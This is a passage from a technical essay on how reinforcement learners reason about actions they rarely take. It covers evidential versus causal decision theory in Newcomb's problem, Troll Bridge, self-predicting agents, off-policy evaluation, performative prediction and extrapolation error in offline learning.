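An observer might call one of these learners evidential and the other causal, although they run the same program with the same starting estimates and the same random numbers. The only difference is what the predictor can see. A learner that began by one-boxing against the predictor of usual actions might cycle, as in the earlier example. But if its exploration faded without ending, its policy could settle only on two-boxing, by the ratifiability theorem of Bell and colleagues.

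Predictors can also fall between these extremes. Let v be the probability that the predictor foresees a trial, and suppose that it otherwise forecasts the usual action. For a learner that usually takes both boxes, a trial of one-boxing pays 10v on average, against the usual 5. For a learner that usually takes one, a trial of two-boxing pays

5v + 15(1 − v) = 15 − 10v

against the usual 10. Both comparisons favour one-boxing if v is above 0.5 and two-boxing if it is below. With the traditional prizes of a million dollars and a thousand, the threshold is 0.001, so a predictor that foresaw one trial in five hundred would be enough to teach one-boxing. An experimenter who reports that a learner one-boxes therefore also needs to report whether the predictor had access to the learner's random numbers.

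### Is reinforcement learning causal or evidential?

Oesterheld's 2018 note argues that learning from reward leads to EDT. It considers a learner that follows the *law of effect*, doing whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Such a learner in effect compares the average reward that came after each action. With enough data, the average for action a approaches E(U | a), which is what EDT maximises. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it worth stating, because people are often surprised to hear EDT described as doing what has worked well in the past.

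The opposing view is that reinforcement learning is causal. In its standard model, nothing in the environment causes the learner's action. The learner sets it, much as the outsider does in Pearl's do(a). Exploration supports this reading because it turns the learner's experience into a randomised trial. If a random number picks the action and nobody foresees the number, the action carries no information about any hidden fact s that it doesn't influence. P(s | a) then equals P(s), and the average reward in the trials estimates E(U | do(a)). A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, a post about agents that use logical inductors, describes exploration as cutting as many links as possible between an agent and whatever predicts it. Some of those links would have been useful to keep, such as a partner's ability to foresee that the agent will cooperate.

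Both arguments can be right about the same learner, because an average depends on which rounds it includes. Suppose a learner usually takes one box for a thousand rounds, then usually takes both for another thousand. It makes random trials in 1% of rounds throughout, and the predictor forecasts only its usual action.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds | 10 (990 times) | 15 (10 times) |
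| Next 1,000 rounds | 0 (10 times) | 5 (990 times) |
| Average over all rounds | 9.9 | 5.1 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more within each period, as a causal decision theorist would expect. Over the whole record, however, one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, exactly the values that EDT assigns when the predictor is 99% accurate. A learner that gave all its past rewards equal weight would now take one box. It would need about 980 more trials of two-boxing, or some 98,000 rounds, before two-boxing looked better again. A learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting estimates of 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing would instead take both boxes, because ten recent failures would have lowered its estimate for one-boxing to about 3.5. Weighting each reward by the inverse of its action's probability, a standard statistical correction, also favours two-boxing, with an average of 10 against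 5 for one-boxing.

Two-boxing against the predictor of policies isn't evidence for CDT, though, because EDT recommends it too. That predictor's forecast is independent of the act, so an evidential agent that knows its own policy learns nothing about the forecast from what it does. Like a causal agent, it values two-boxing at 5 more than one-boxing. The two theories disagree about the predictor that foresees every act. There the exploring learner one-boxes, as EDT recommends, while CDT recommends two-boxing, assuming that the forecast is already fixed and the act can't influence it.

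On these two tests, Oesterheld's description fits the exploring learner better, but only if EDT evaluates single acts. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT has two natural extensions to sequences of decisions, while CDT has only one. An evidential agent can condition on its next action or on its whole policy, and an agent that conditioned on its policy would one-box against both predictors.

### When an overseer gives the rewards

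The source of the reward also matters. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score it receives from an overseer. The overseer scores each action by the expected utility of the result. It can calculate this expectation causally or evidentially, so its decision theory may conflict with the agent's.

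Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time and the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has won, they learn nothing more about the outcome from the agent's action, so the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. An evidential agent then takes one box, while a causal agent takes both.

Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice directly causes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree about which choice scores higher. Both take one box under the evidential overseer and two under the causal one, so an observer of the agent would learn about the overseer's decision theory rather than the agent's.

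After the agent has acted, causal and evidential theorists agree that the evidential figure is the more accurate estimate of what it has won. But if an overseer scores the agent with that estimate, the agent will choose as EDT recommends. To make it choose as CDT recommends, a causal overseer has to give scores that they know are less accurate.

Oesterheld's analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it leaves open whether existing reinforcement learning algorithms are causal, evidential or neither. It does imply that this question matters most when rewards depend on observed outcomes, because the agent's own way of estimating those rewards then determines what it does.

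### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge* is a decision problem that tests how agents reason about their own actions. An agent chooses whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. *Musings on Exploration* gives a version for agents that explore. Staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing safely is worth 1, but the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent's exploration step is active, which makes crossing worth 0.

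An agent that starts out expecting little from crossing will cross only as a random trial. Every trial ends in an explosion, so it learns that crossing is worth 0 and stays where it is. That value accurately summarizes its trials, but it is wrong for deliberate crossing, which would be safe. More exploration would only produce more explosions. An agent that starts out expecting crossing to be worth 0.9 crosses deliberately, receives 1, and has good reason to keep crossing.

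*Musings on Exploration* argues that this isn't a good objection to EDT with exploration, because one could devise a similar trap for almost any agent. Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, also finds this version unfair and proposes two tests for a troll problem that would reveal a real fault:

- The agent should fail whatever its starting beliefs are.
- It should still seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine.

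The exploration version fails the first test, since an optimistic agent crosses safely. A stricter troll could also punish anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings. No agent could then build up such a record, so every agent would fail. But this version fails the second test, because no agent could cross safely whatever it did.

The original version, for agents that reason by proof, passes both. The post *Troll Bridge* sets the value of crossing safely at 10, of staying at 0 and of being blown up at −10. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's formal system is inconsistent, which is also the only case in which such an agent would take an action that it had proved to be bad. The argument again uses Löb's theorem:

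1. Suppose the agent crosses, although the system has proved that crossing yields −10.
2. Given the agent's program, it crosses only if the system has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. The system has then proved that crossing yields two different payoffs, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does yield −10.
5. So if the system proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves it, and the agent stays put.

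If the system is in fact consistent, the troll would have let the agent cross. Demski suggests blocking the argument at the step where a proof that crossing is bad stops the agent from crossing. The agent would keep a separate counterfactual estimate of 10 for crossing and act on that. The proof would then fail, and the agent would never acquire the bad conditional expectation. Demski hasn't yet constructed an agent that does this in general.

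Separate counterfactual estimates create another problem. Demski describes a repeated Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1 and a perfect predictor. The agent mostly believes that two-boxing always pays 1 more, while under a rival hypothesis one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 1. If the agent one-boxes as an experiment and receives 10, the result agrees with the rival hypothesis. But the agent also concludes that it would have received 11 by taking both boxes, and nothing tests that figure. With conditional bets, a round of one-boxing would at least not support a false belief about two-boxing, since the market would refund every bet about it. With separate estimates, the bets on the untaken action stand, so the rival hypothesis probably loses whatever it staked on them.

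A colleague of Demski's suggested that the agent might be reasonable to think this way. It may believe that the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes as a random experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent one-boxed deliberately. Unlike the troll, this predictor rewards exploration instead of punishing it, and the agent's experiments can't rule out such a predictor.

### Making the trials predictable

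To make trials predictable, *Predictable Exploration* proposes that the agent explore in a pattern that others can foresee. A trial of one-boxing would then show what happens when the predictor expects one-boxing.

The first obstacle is that the agent can foresee the pattern too, so it knows in each round which action it will take and has no reliable expectations for the others, as in the five-and-ten problem. The second is that in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent announces that it will try cooperating, its opponent can defect, and the agent learns that cooperating leads to a poor outcome.

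To deal with exploitation, the post suggests exploring whole policies instead of single actions. One such policy is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the opponent's. An opponent who foresees this has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that the policy works well. But some types of agent would defect anyway. A shrewd opponent might also defect against this policy and cooperate only with more generous ones, to teach the agent to be more generous.

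To deal with the agent's foresight, the post suggests *early exploration*. A market that has run for only a short time chooses the policy, and sometimes explores. The agent then runs the market for longer and uses the better-informed result to carry out the policy. The early market can't predict its own exploration, but other agents that think for longer can predict it. However, a less intelligent version of the agent makes the important choice, and the post has no precise way to decide how early is too early.

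*An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that once the early stage has chosen, the later stages have information about which actions the agent won't take, so the problem of conditioning on those actions returns. The post describes a test environment in which an agent receives an observation that reveals whether it is about to explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can estimate what each action leads to, but it loses any other information in the observation. If it uses the observation, some actions have probability zero, and it is unclear how to evaluate them.

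Commenters on the post disagreed about whether agents should need exploration at all. One called it a hack and thought an agent's ordinary uncertainty before it finishes thinking should be enough. Another replied that nearly all algorithms for choosing among slot machines rely on exploration. The response was that early trials in those problems provide information for later rounds, whereas here the agent explores just to make its counterfactuals well defined, even in a decision it faces only once.

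### An agent that predicts itself

Another approach, developed in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), is for a Bayesian agent to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. A conventional Bayesian agent such as AIXI assigns probabilities to possible environments, whereas this agent assigns them to possible *universes*, each of which includes both the environment and the agent's own behaviour. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs as though it had just seen itself take that action. The action can therefore be evidence about other agents that may resemble the agent itself.

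This is the version of EDT that conditions on single actions. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

One of their examples is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is unrelated to its own. Cooperating gets an agent 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy (2 instead of 1), and 1 less if it isn't, whatever the other does. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

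Let m be the prior probability that a policy would defect in every round so far, given that the other player did too. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Suppose α is 10% and m halves in each of the early rounds. The agents begin by defecting, and the probability of a copy rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. They cooperate from the fifth round onwards, though neither has tried cooperation before, at random or otherwise. Each infers what will happen if it cooperates from the fact that the other has always matched its own move. If α is too low compared with the value that m approaches, they defect for ever.

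A conventional Bayesian agent can behave the same way for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues give it a prior probability of α that the environment copies its move. The agent comes to believe that its cooperation causes the other player's. This is false, because the other player is a separate agent choosing at the same time. The agent converges to cooperation if α is above the same threshold. An observer could watch both agents cooperate forever without learning which one reasons causally.

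The theory still needs assumptions about untaken actions. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's model to give every possible history a positive probability, so that every conditional expectation is well defined. They call this condition a *grain of uncertainty*. An agent can meet it by giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. The condition ensures that the agent has a belief about each untaken action, but the belief may be inaccurate.

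In the long run, an agent may become certain that it will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define its beliefs about defecting in that case as the limit of a series of models in which defection becomes less and less likely. The limit depends on the series. If the agents cooperate together with probability 1 − ε and defect together with probability ε, then one agent's defection implies the other's, even as ε shrinks to zero. If instead the rare event is that one agent defects while the other cooperates, the first agent expects a payoff of 3 from defecting and won't cooperate. Both series end in certain mutual cooperation, so watching the agents cooperate can't show which series gives the right beliefs about defection.

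Their theorems about learning have a similar limit. If the agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, its predictions about what actually happens converge to the truth, but its beliefs about actions it doesn't take may stay wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, where agents must also learn what rewards they will get, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium under some beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts, such as the dogmatic ones described earlier.

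Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, since exploring only when it seems worthwhile is often not enough. One stronger method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true. The researchers leave adapting this method to agents that predict themselves for future research.

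## What can records of past choices say about actions that were rarely or never taken?

An investigator often wants to know how a different policy would have performed but has only a log of the actions an agent took and the rewards it received. Hospitals, advertisers and websites face this problem, which statisticians call *off-policy evaluation*, whenever a trial would be costly or dangerous. Statistical methods give good estimates for actions the agent took reasonably often, provided that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy. For actions it never took, the estimates depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the log.

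### Reweighting the log

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two articles at random, A with 90% probability and B with 10%. Over 10,000 visits, A gets 450 clicks from 9,000 showings and B gets 80 clicks from 1,000. The site's editors want to know how many clicks they would get if they always showed B.

*Importance weighting* answers such questions for any policy. Write π_b for the policy that produced the log and π_e for the policy to evaluate. If round i of n had situation xᵢ, action aᵢ and reward rᵢ, then

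estimate = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π_e(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

A reward counts for more if the new policy takes the action more often than the old one did. For the policy of always showing B, every round with A has weight 0 and every round with B has weight 1/0.1 = 10. The 80 clicks therefore count as 800, which is 8% of 10,000. The method works because an action appears in the log with probability π_b, which cancels the π_b in the denominator and leaves π_e.

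The cancellation requires *overlap*, which means that the old policy has some chance of taking each action the new policy would take. Suppose the site also has an article C, which it has never shown. Every round in the log then has weight 0 for the policy of always showing C. The formula therefore estimates that C would get no clicks, however popular it would have been, and the investigator sees no sign of the problem in the calculation.

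Rare actions cause a milder version of the same trouble. If the old policy takes an action with probability p, and its rewards have mean μ and variance σ², the estimate for always taking it has a variance of

[(σ² + μ²)/p − μ²] / n

This grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. For article B, with a true click rate of 8% and 10,000 visits, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is:

| Share of visitors who see B | Expected showings of B | Typical error in the estimate |
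|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.9 percentage points |

In the last row, each click on B has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. There is a 45% chance that the log contains no clicks on B, which would make the estimate zero.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduce this problem by combining the weights with a model R̂ that predicts the reward of each action. The *doubly robust* estimate is

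estimate = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π_e(a | xᵢ) · R̂(xᵢ, a) + (π_e(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · (rᵢ − R̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The inner sum is the reward that the model predicts for the new policy, and the rest of the bracket uses the log to correct the model's errors. Suppose the site's model predicts a click rate of 7% for B, or 70 clicks from 1,000 showings, but there were 80. The ten extra clicks each have a weight of 10 and together add one percentage point, so the estimate is again 8%.

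The model helps when, by chance, the site shows B more or less often than expected. If 1,050 visitors had seen B and 84 had clicked, plain weighting would give 8.4%, although the click rate was 8%. The model would have predicted 73.5 clicks, so the doubly robust estimate would be 7% plus a correction of 1.05 percentage points, or 8.05%. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the probabilities or the reward model is accurate.

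For an action the agent never took, though, the correction is always zero, so the estimate is whatever the model predicts, and more data of the same kind will never change it. The investigator's estimate has the same weakness as the two-boxing learner's estimate of 4 for one-boxing.

A learner's log needs extra care because the probability of each action changes during learning. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) shows that the doubly robust estimate remains unbiased if each round uses the probabilities in force at the time and a reward model based only on earlier rounds. The estimate's variance still depends mainly on how closely those probabilities resemble the evaluated policy, so rounds after the learner has nearly abandoned an action add little information about policies that often take it. In *Doubly Robust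 Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) advise against using the same log to choose a policy and to evaluate it. A policy picked because it did well in a log will tend to look better than it is.

### Bounds for actions that the agent never took

Without overlap, an investigator who knows the range of possible rewards can still calculate a best and a worst case. Suppose every reward lies between ℓ and u, and the new policy would spend a share w of its rounds on actions missing from the log. Let V₁ be the contribution of its other rounds, which the log identifies. The new policy's value then lies between

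V₁ + ℓw and V₁ + uw

For example, if the news site showed A to 90% of visitors and C to the rest, A would contribute 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% to the overall click rate. C's click rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. The width of this interval, w(u − ℓ), is 10 percentage points here and doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so a longer log would only make the 4.5% estimate more precise.

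Economists call these Manski bounds, after the same Charles Manski who studied the ultimatum game. They are most useful when the known action is already close to the best possible. If the diner who always orders the lamb rates it 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, she loses at most one point by never ordering the fish. If she rates the lamb at 3, we can't tell from the receipts whether she is making a large mistake.

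Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the bounds by assuming that an action has similar results in similar situations. Let μ(x) be the expected reward of some action in situation x, and d(x, x′) a measure of how different two situations are. They assume that

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for some number L. Suppose the site gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1 for interest in sport, and shows a sports article only to visitors who score at least 0.5. If the click rate at 0.5 is 10% and L is 0.2, the rate for visitors who score 0.3 must lie within 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percentage points of that, between 6% and 14%. The investigator repeats this from every situation where the site did show the article, and keeps the tightest limits. Khan and colleagues prove that no method could give tighter bounds on the policy's value from the same assumption, even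 with unlimited data.

They tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, during which Yahoo picked the featured article at random. They kept only records that could have come from a policy that showed some visitors only the more promising articles. They then used these records to evaluate less selective policies, which lacked overlap for 4.3% to 16.8% of the data. With L set to 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. Predictions from a reward model alone were too high compared with estimates from the full random data, while the intervals for larger values of L consistently overlapped with those estimates.

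The result depends on L. The log can show that a value of L is too small, and in a test on a different dataset, larger samples counted against values of 1 and 2. But no amount of data can show that a value is large enough, because rewards may vary much more sharply in situations where the agent never took the action. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend working out how smooth the rewards would have to be to support a decision, then judging whether that is plausible.

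This kind of smoothness also doesn't help with an action that the agent has never taken in any situation, because there is no known reward to start from. One could instead assume that similar actions have similar results. Manski makes a comparable assumption about drugs, that both benefits and side effects increase with the dose. Doses lie on a scale, but it is hard to see what scale would connect one-boxing to two-boxing.

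### The reward and the learner's opinion of it

All of these methods estimate the payoff an action would in fact have had, which can differ greatly from the payoff the learner believes it would have had. Consider the four one-boxers described earlier. If an investigator has records of other players who took both boxes against the same predictor and received 5 each time, those records support an estimate of 5 for two-boxing, whichever of the four agents is being studied. Yet the agents themselves expect two-boxing to yield 5, 7, 0 and 15.

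Worst-case bounds on rewards don't limit what a learner believes about them either. Every reward in Newcomb's problem is between 0 and 15, but a learner's stored estimate for an action it avoids could be −1,000. Off-policy evaluation can help show that a belief is false once the investigator knows what the belief is. To find that out, the investigator must either know how the learner forms its beliefs or have a way to read them directly.

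### A log of Newcomb's problem

The estimates can also be wrong about the rewards themselves, even with full overlap. Consider an agent that one-boxes at random 90% of the time in the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use. The predictor also forecasts one-boxing 90% of the time, independently of the agent's act. A typical log of 1,000 rounds looks like this:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Average reward |
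|---|---|---|---|
| Agent took one box | 810 rounds, paying 10 | 90 rounds, paying 0 | 9 |
| Agent took both boxes | 90 rounds, paying 15 | 10 rounds, paying 5 | 14 |

To evaluate the policy of always taking both boxes, we weight each two-boxing round by 1/0.1 = 10. These rounds paid 1,400 in total, so the estimate is 10 × 1,400 / 1,000 = 14. For the policy of always taking one box, we weight each one-boxing round by 1/0.9, and the estimate is 9.

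| Policy | Importance-weighted estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 9 | 10 |
| Always two-box | 14 | 5 |

The method estimates that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing, when it actually yields 5 less. A longer log would only make these wrong estimates more precise. A doubly robust estimate has the same fault, because a reward model fitted to this log would also predict 9 and 14.

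The weights correct for how often the agent took each action, but they don't change the predictor's forecasts. The figure of 14 is therefore the average reward for taking both boxes while the predictor still expects one-boxing 90% of the time. If the agent took both boxes every time, the predictor would expect it to. An investigator who uses the estimate to choose a new policy is making the same causal assumption that CDT makes about single acts, which is that the forecast stays fixed when the act changes.

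If the predictor instead foresees every act, the agent receives 10 in each of its 900 one-boxing rounds and 5 in each of its 100 two-boxing rounds, and importance weighting gives 10 and 5. These figures are correct for an agent that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, respectively. However, a causal decision theorist would say that taking both boxes in the 900 one-boxing rounds would have yielded 15, because the opaque box was already full, so two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 on average. The estimate of 5 misses this causal effect because the agent's acts correlate with the contents of the box. Importance weighting measures causal effects only if, within each situation, nothing else that affects the reward correlates with the act.

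An investigator with logs from several policies can do better. Against the predictor of policies, two-boxing yields 14 on average when the agent one-boxes 90% of the time, 11 when it does so 60% of the time, and 8 at 30%. A straight line through these points gives the correct value, 5, for an agent that never one-boxes. But the untaken option is now a whole policy instead of an action, and the investigator still has to assume that the line extends to it, which the logs can't confirm.

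### Data that respond to the model

Machine learning researchers study the same difficulty under the name *performative prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay. If the bank thinks a borrower is risky, it charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The bank's predictions therefore affect the data it later uses to judge them.

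Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use the model. The framework distinguishes two ways to score a new model θ′:

- its average error on D(θ), the data produced under the old model
- its average error on D(θ′), the data that it would itself produce

In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, a model's *decoupled performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that arises when another model is deployed, and its *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that arises when it is deployed itself. In the Newcomb log, 14 corresponds to a decoupled score for two-boxing, and 5 to its score in the environment that two-boxing creates.

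Like the policies described earlier, a model can be performatively stable without being optimal, meaning without having the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose a feature X is either 1 or −1, and a model predicts that some event has a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a more confident prediction makes the outcome more one-sided. If the model's owner starts with θ = 0 and keeps refitting it to the latest data, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, where the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Yet the performative risk, which is the average squared error in this example, is lowest at about θ = 0.33. There the model's probabilities are too extreme, but they also make the outcomes easier to predict.

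Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved. Under these conditions, all stable and optimal models are close together. In Newcomb's problem they are far apart, because the stable policy earns 5 and the optimal one earns 10.

They also describe D(θ) in causal terms, as the result of an outside intervention that sets the model. This clarifies the error in the Newcomb log, which came from intervening on the act alone rather than from causal reasoning itself. That intervention gives the figure of 14. Because a player's policy affects what the predictor expects, intervening on the policy would give 5.

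Researchers have since removed some of the conditions on stability. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, still describes the basic difficulty as a cycle in which each refitted model changes the data again. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, however the data respond, any learning algorithm converges to stability if its average shortfall against the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks to zero. Finding an optimal model is harder. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that data exist only for models already deployed, so the search requires "counterfactual extrapolation".

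In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to agents that repeatedly replace their own policies. They define the *direct* improvement from a new policy as the gain it would bring if the world kept responding to the old one. In the Newcomb log, the old policy earns 9.5 per round, so switching to constant two-boxing is a direct improvement of 14 − 9.5 = 4.5. Once the predictor responds to the new policy, the switch is a loss of 4.5 per round.

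Their simulations, which included two simple forms of poker, compared a simple evaluation of each proposed policy with a more demanding one in which the surroundings responded. In 51 of 90 decisions, none of the options that looked best in the simple evaluation was among the best in the more demanding one. In a further poker experiment, 2.5% of the apparent improvements turned out to be harmful when the other players had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did when they had eight.

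Wang and colleagues suggest saving resource-intensive tests for proposals where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, this cut the average loss from choosing the wrong policy from 0.0435 to 0.0055, compared with spreading the tests evenly. The benefit was small in one of the poker games and unclear in another set of multi-agent games. The method requires trying out new policies in an environment that responds to them, and a log can't replace that environment.

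### Learners that train on a log

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a learner is in the same position as the investigator, because it trains on a fixed log and cannot try anything itself until training is over. It still has to compare all the available actions, including those missing from the log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes this comparison as using value estimates to ask a counterfactual question.

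If the learner stores its estimates in a table, its estimate for an action missing from the log stays at its starting value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that Q-learning on a fixed log finds the best policy for an altered world. In that world, taking a missing action ends the task and gives a reward equal to the learner's starting estimate for that action.

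Most modern learners use a neural network instead of a table. Training the network on some actions also changes its estimates for others, and these can become badly wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*. It spreads because Q-learning values an action by the reward plus the highest estimate available in the next situation:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the weight on the future. Suppose the best action in the log for situation s′ is worth 5, but the network happens to estimate 8 for an action missing from the log. The learner then uses 8 to value whatever leads to s′. An agent that could act would try the missing action, find that it disappoints and lower the estimate. A learner limited to the log never finds out.

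Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard algorithm on a simulated hopping robot with three kinds of data, each covering a million steps:

- everything that another agent had experienced during its training, with a lot of random variation in its actions
- the experience of an agent that trained at the same time on the same data, but was also free to act
- the actions of an expert

In all three cases, the learner did much worse than the agent that had supplied the data, and its value estimates became unstable or grew without limit. When it trained alongside an acting agent on identical data, it did worse in every trial. With the expert's data, it soon preferred actions that the expert never took. Fujimoto and colleagues then restricted the learner to actions resembling those in the data. In every task they tried, this version matched or beat the agent that had supplied the data.

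### Two learners with the same experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied pairs of learners on 57 Atari video games. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movements developed adequate vision. In each pair, an active learner played the game and a passive learner only received the data. Both had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in the random numbers with which their networks started.

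The passive learners generally played badly. After 100 million steps, the active and passive learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. They tended to agree about the value of actions the active learner usually took, and agreed less about the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive learner greatly overestimated some values. So even someone who knew the design, the training rule and the complete data would still have needed a learner's starting values to work out its beliefs about rarely taken actions.

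In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally for a while and then made an identical copy. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on data from the original's games. The copy quickly lost its skill in all but the easiest games, even when it only had to predict the total reward that followed each action. It learned to predict the results of the original's usual behaviour accurately, but misjudged the actions the original seldom took. When the copy chose for itself, it picked some of the actions it had overrated.

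A learner that overrates an untaken action will therefore take it once it is free to, and an observer can see the mistake. If the learner underrates the action, it will keep avoiding it, so the observer won't see the mistake.

When 10% to 20% of the passive learner's data came from its own play, the gap between the two learners shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. More random exploration by the active learner also helped, because it provided more data about unusual actions.

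### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

Newer algorithms handle missing actions better, but the problem remains. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and then practises in it. The passive learners still generally did worse than the active ones, even though they could use the model to simulate actions missing from their data. Their policies worked well in the simulated environment but led them into real situations that the model predicted badly.

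Training only on expert data made this worse, because experts rarely visit the situations that follow a mistake. Adding data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped, as did letting the passive learner act occasionally. About 10% self-generated data was generally enough to match the active learner. When Chen and colleagues let the passive learner act only after its model had started to predict badly, the average share of self-generated data fell to 5.67%.

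Collecting more data of the same kind may not be enough. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested four standard offline methods on four difficult tasks, with datasets of up to a billion entries, and all four methods failed completely on the hardest task. Missing actions are probably not the only cause, since these tasks also require long sequences of steps.

According to *SMAC* (2026), most offline methods now either keep the learner's actions close to the data, exclude unseen actions when calculating targets, or deliberately lower the estimated values of those actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation of unseen actions as a central problem, though it also cites work in which a small, controlled amount of extrapolation improved results.

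*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows why designers intervene. Its experiments measured the size of an action (for a robot, this might be how hard it pushes) as a fraction of the largest possible. The average size was between 0.62 and 0.84 in four datasets, but between 0.94 and 0.99 for the actions that the trained networks rated highest. The networks had continued an upward trend past the edge of the data. The paper's remedy is to train the network to give very low values to impossible actions, far outside the permitted range, so that its estimates slope downwards beyond the data.

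The method performs well, but its low estimates are not based on evidence that the missing actions are bad. The paper acknowledges that a network cannot learn the true trend beyond its data, so the method lowers the estimates to make the learner choose actions in the data. The designer has in effect given the learner a mild version of the dogmatic prior described earlier. If the learner avoids the missing actions once it is free to act, its own log will lack them too.

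## What can an experimenter learn by changing the situation?

A log can't show what a learner believes about an action missing from it, but an experimenter who controls the learner's situation can produce choices the log would never contain. They can offer the learner extra reward for taking the action it avoids, remove the action it prefers, override its choice, or have it commit in advance to a choice for every situation. How to interpret the results depends on how the learner reasons, which is often what the experimenter wants to find out.

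### Paying the agent to switch

The most direct test is to add a bonus to the untaken action and raise it until the agent switches. Suppose the agent expects a reward of R from its usual action and v from the other, and takes whichever has the higher expected reward. With a bonus of b, it switches once v + b exceeds R. If R is 10 and the agent switches when the bonus passes 3, v must be 7.

This test separates the four one-boxers described earlier, whose records were identical:

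| Agent | Expected reward from two-boxing | Switches when the bonus exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent with correct beliefs | 5 | 5 |
| Causal agent that believes in a fine of 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Greedy learner | 0 | 10 |
| Agent that likes taking one box | 15 | 1 |

The last agent needs the smallest bonus because it values one-boxing at 16, including 6 for the enjoyment, and two-boxing at 15. The greedy learner's figure is based on the assumption that the learner can add an announced bonus to its stored estimate.

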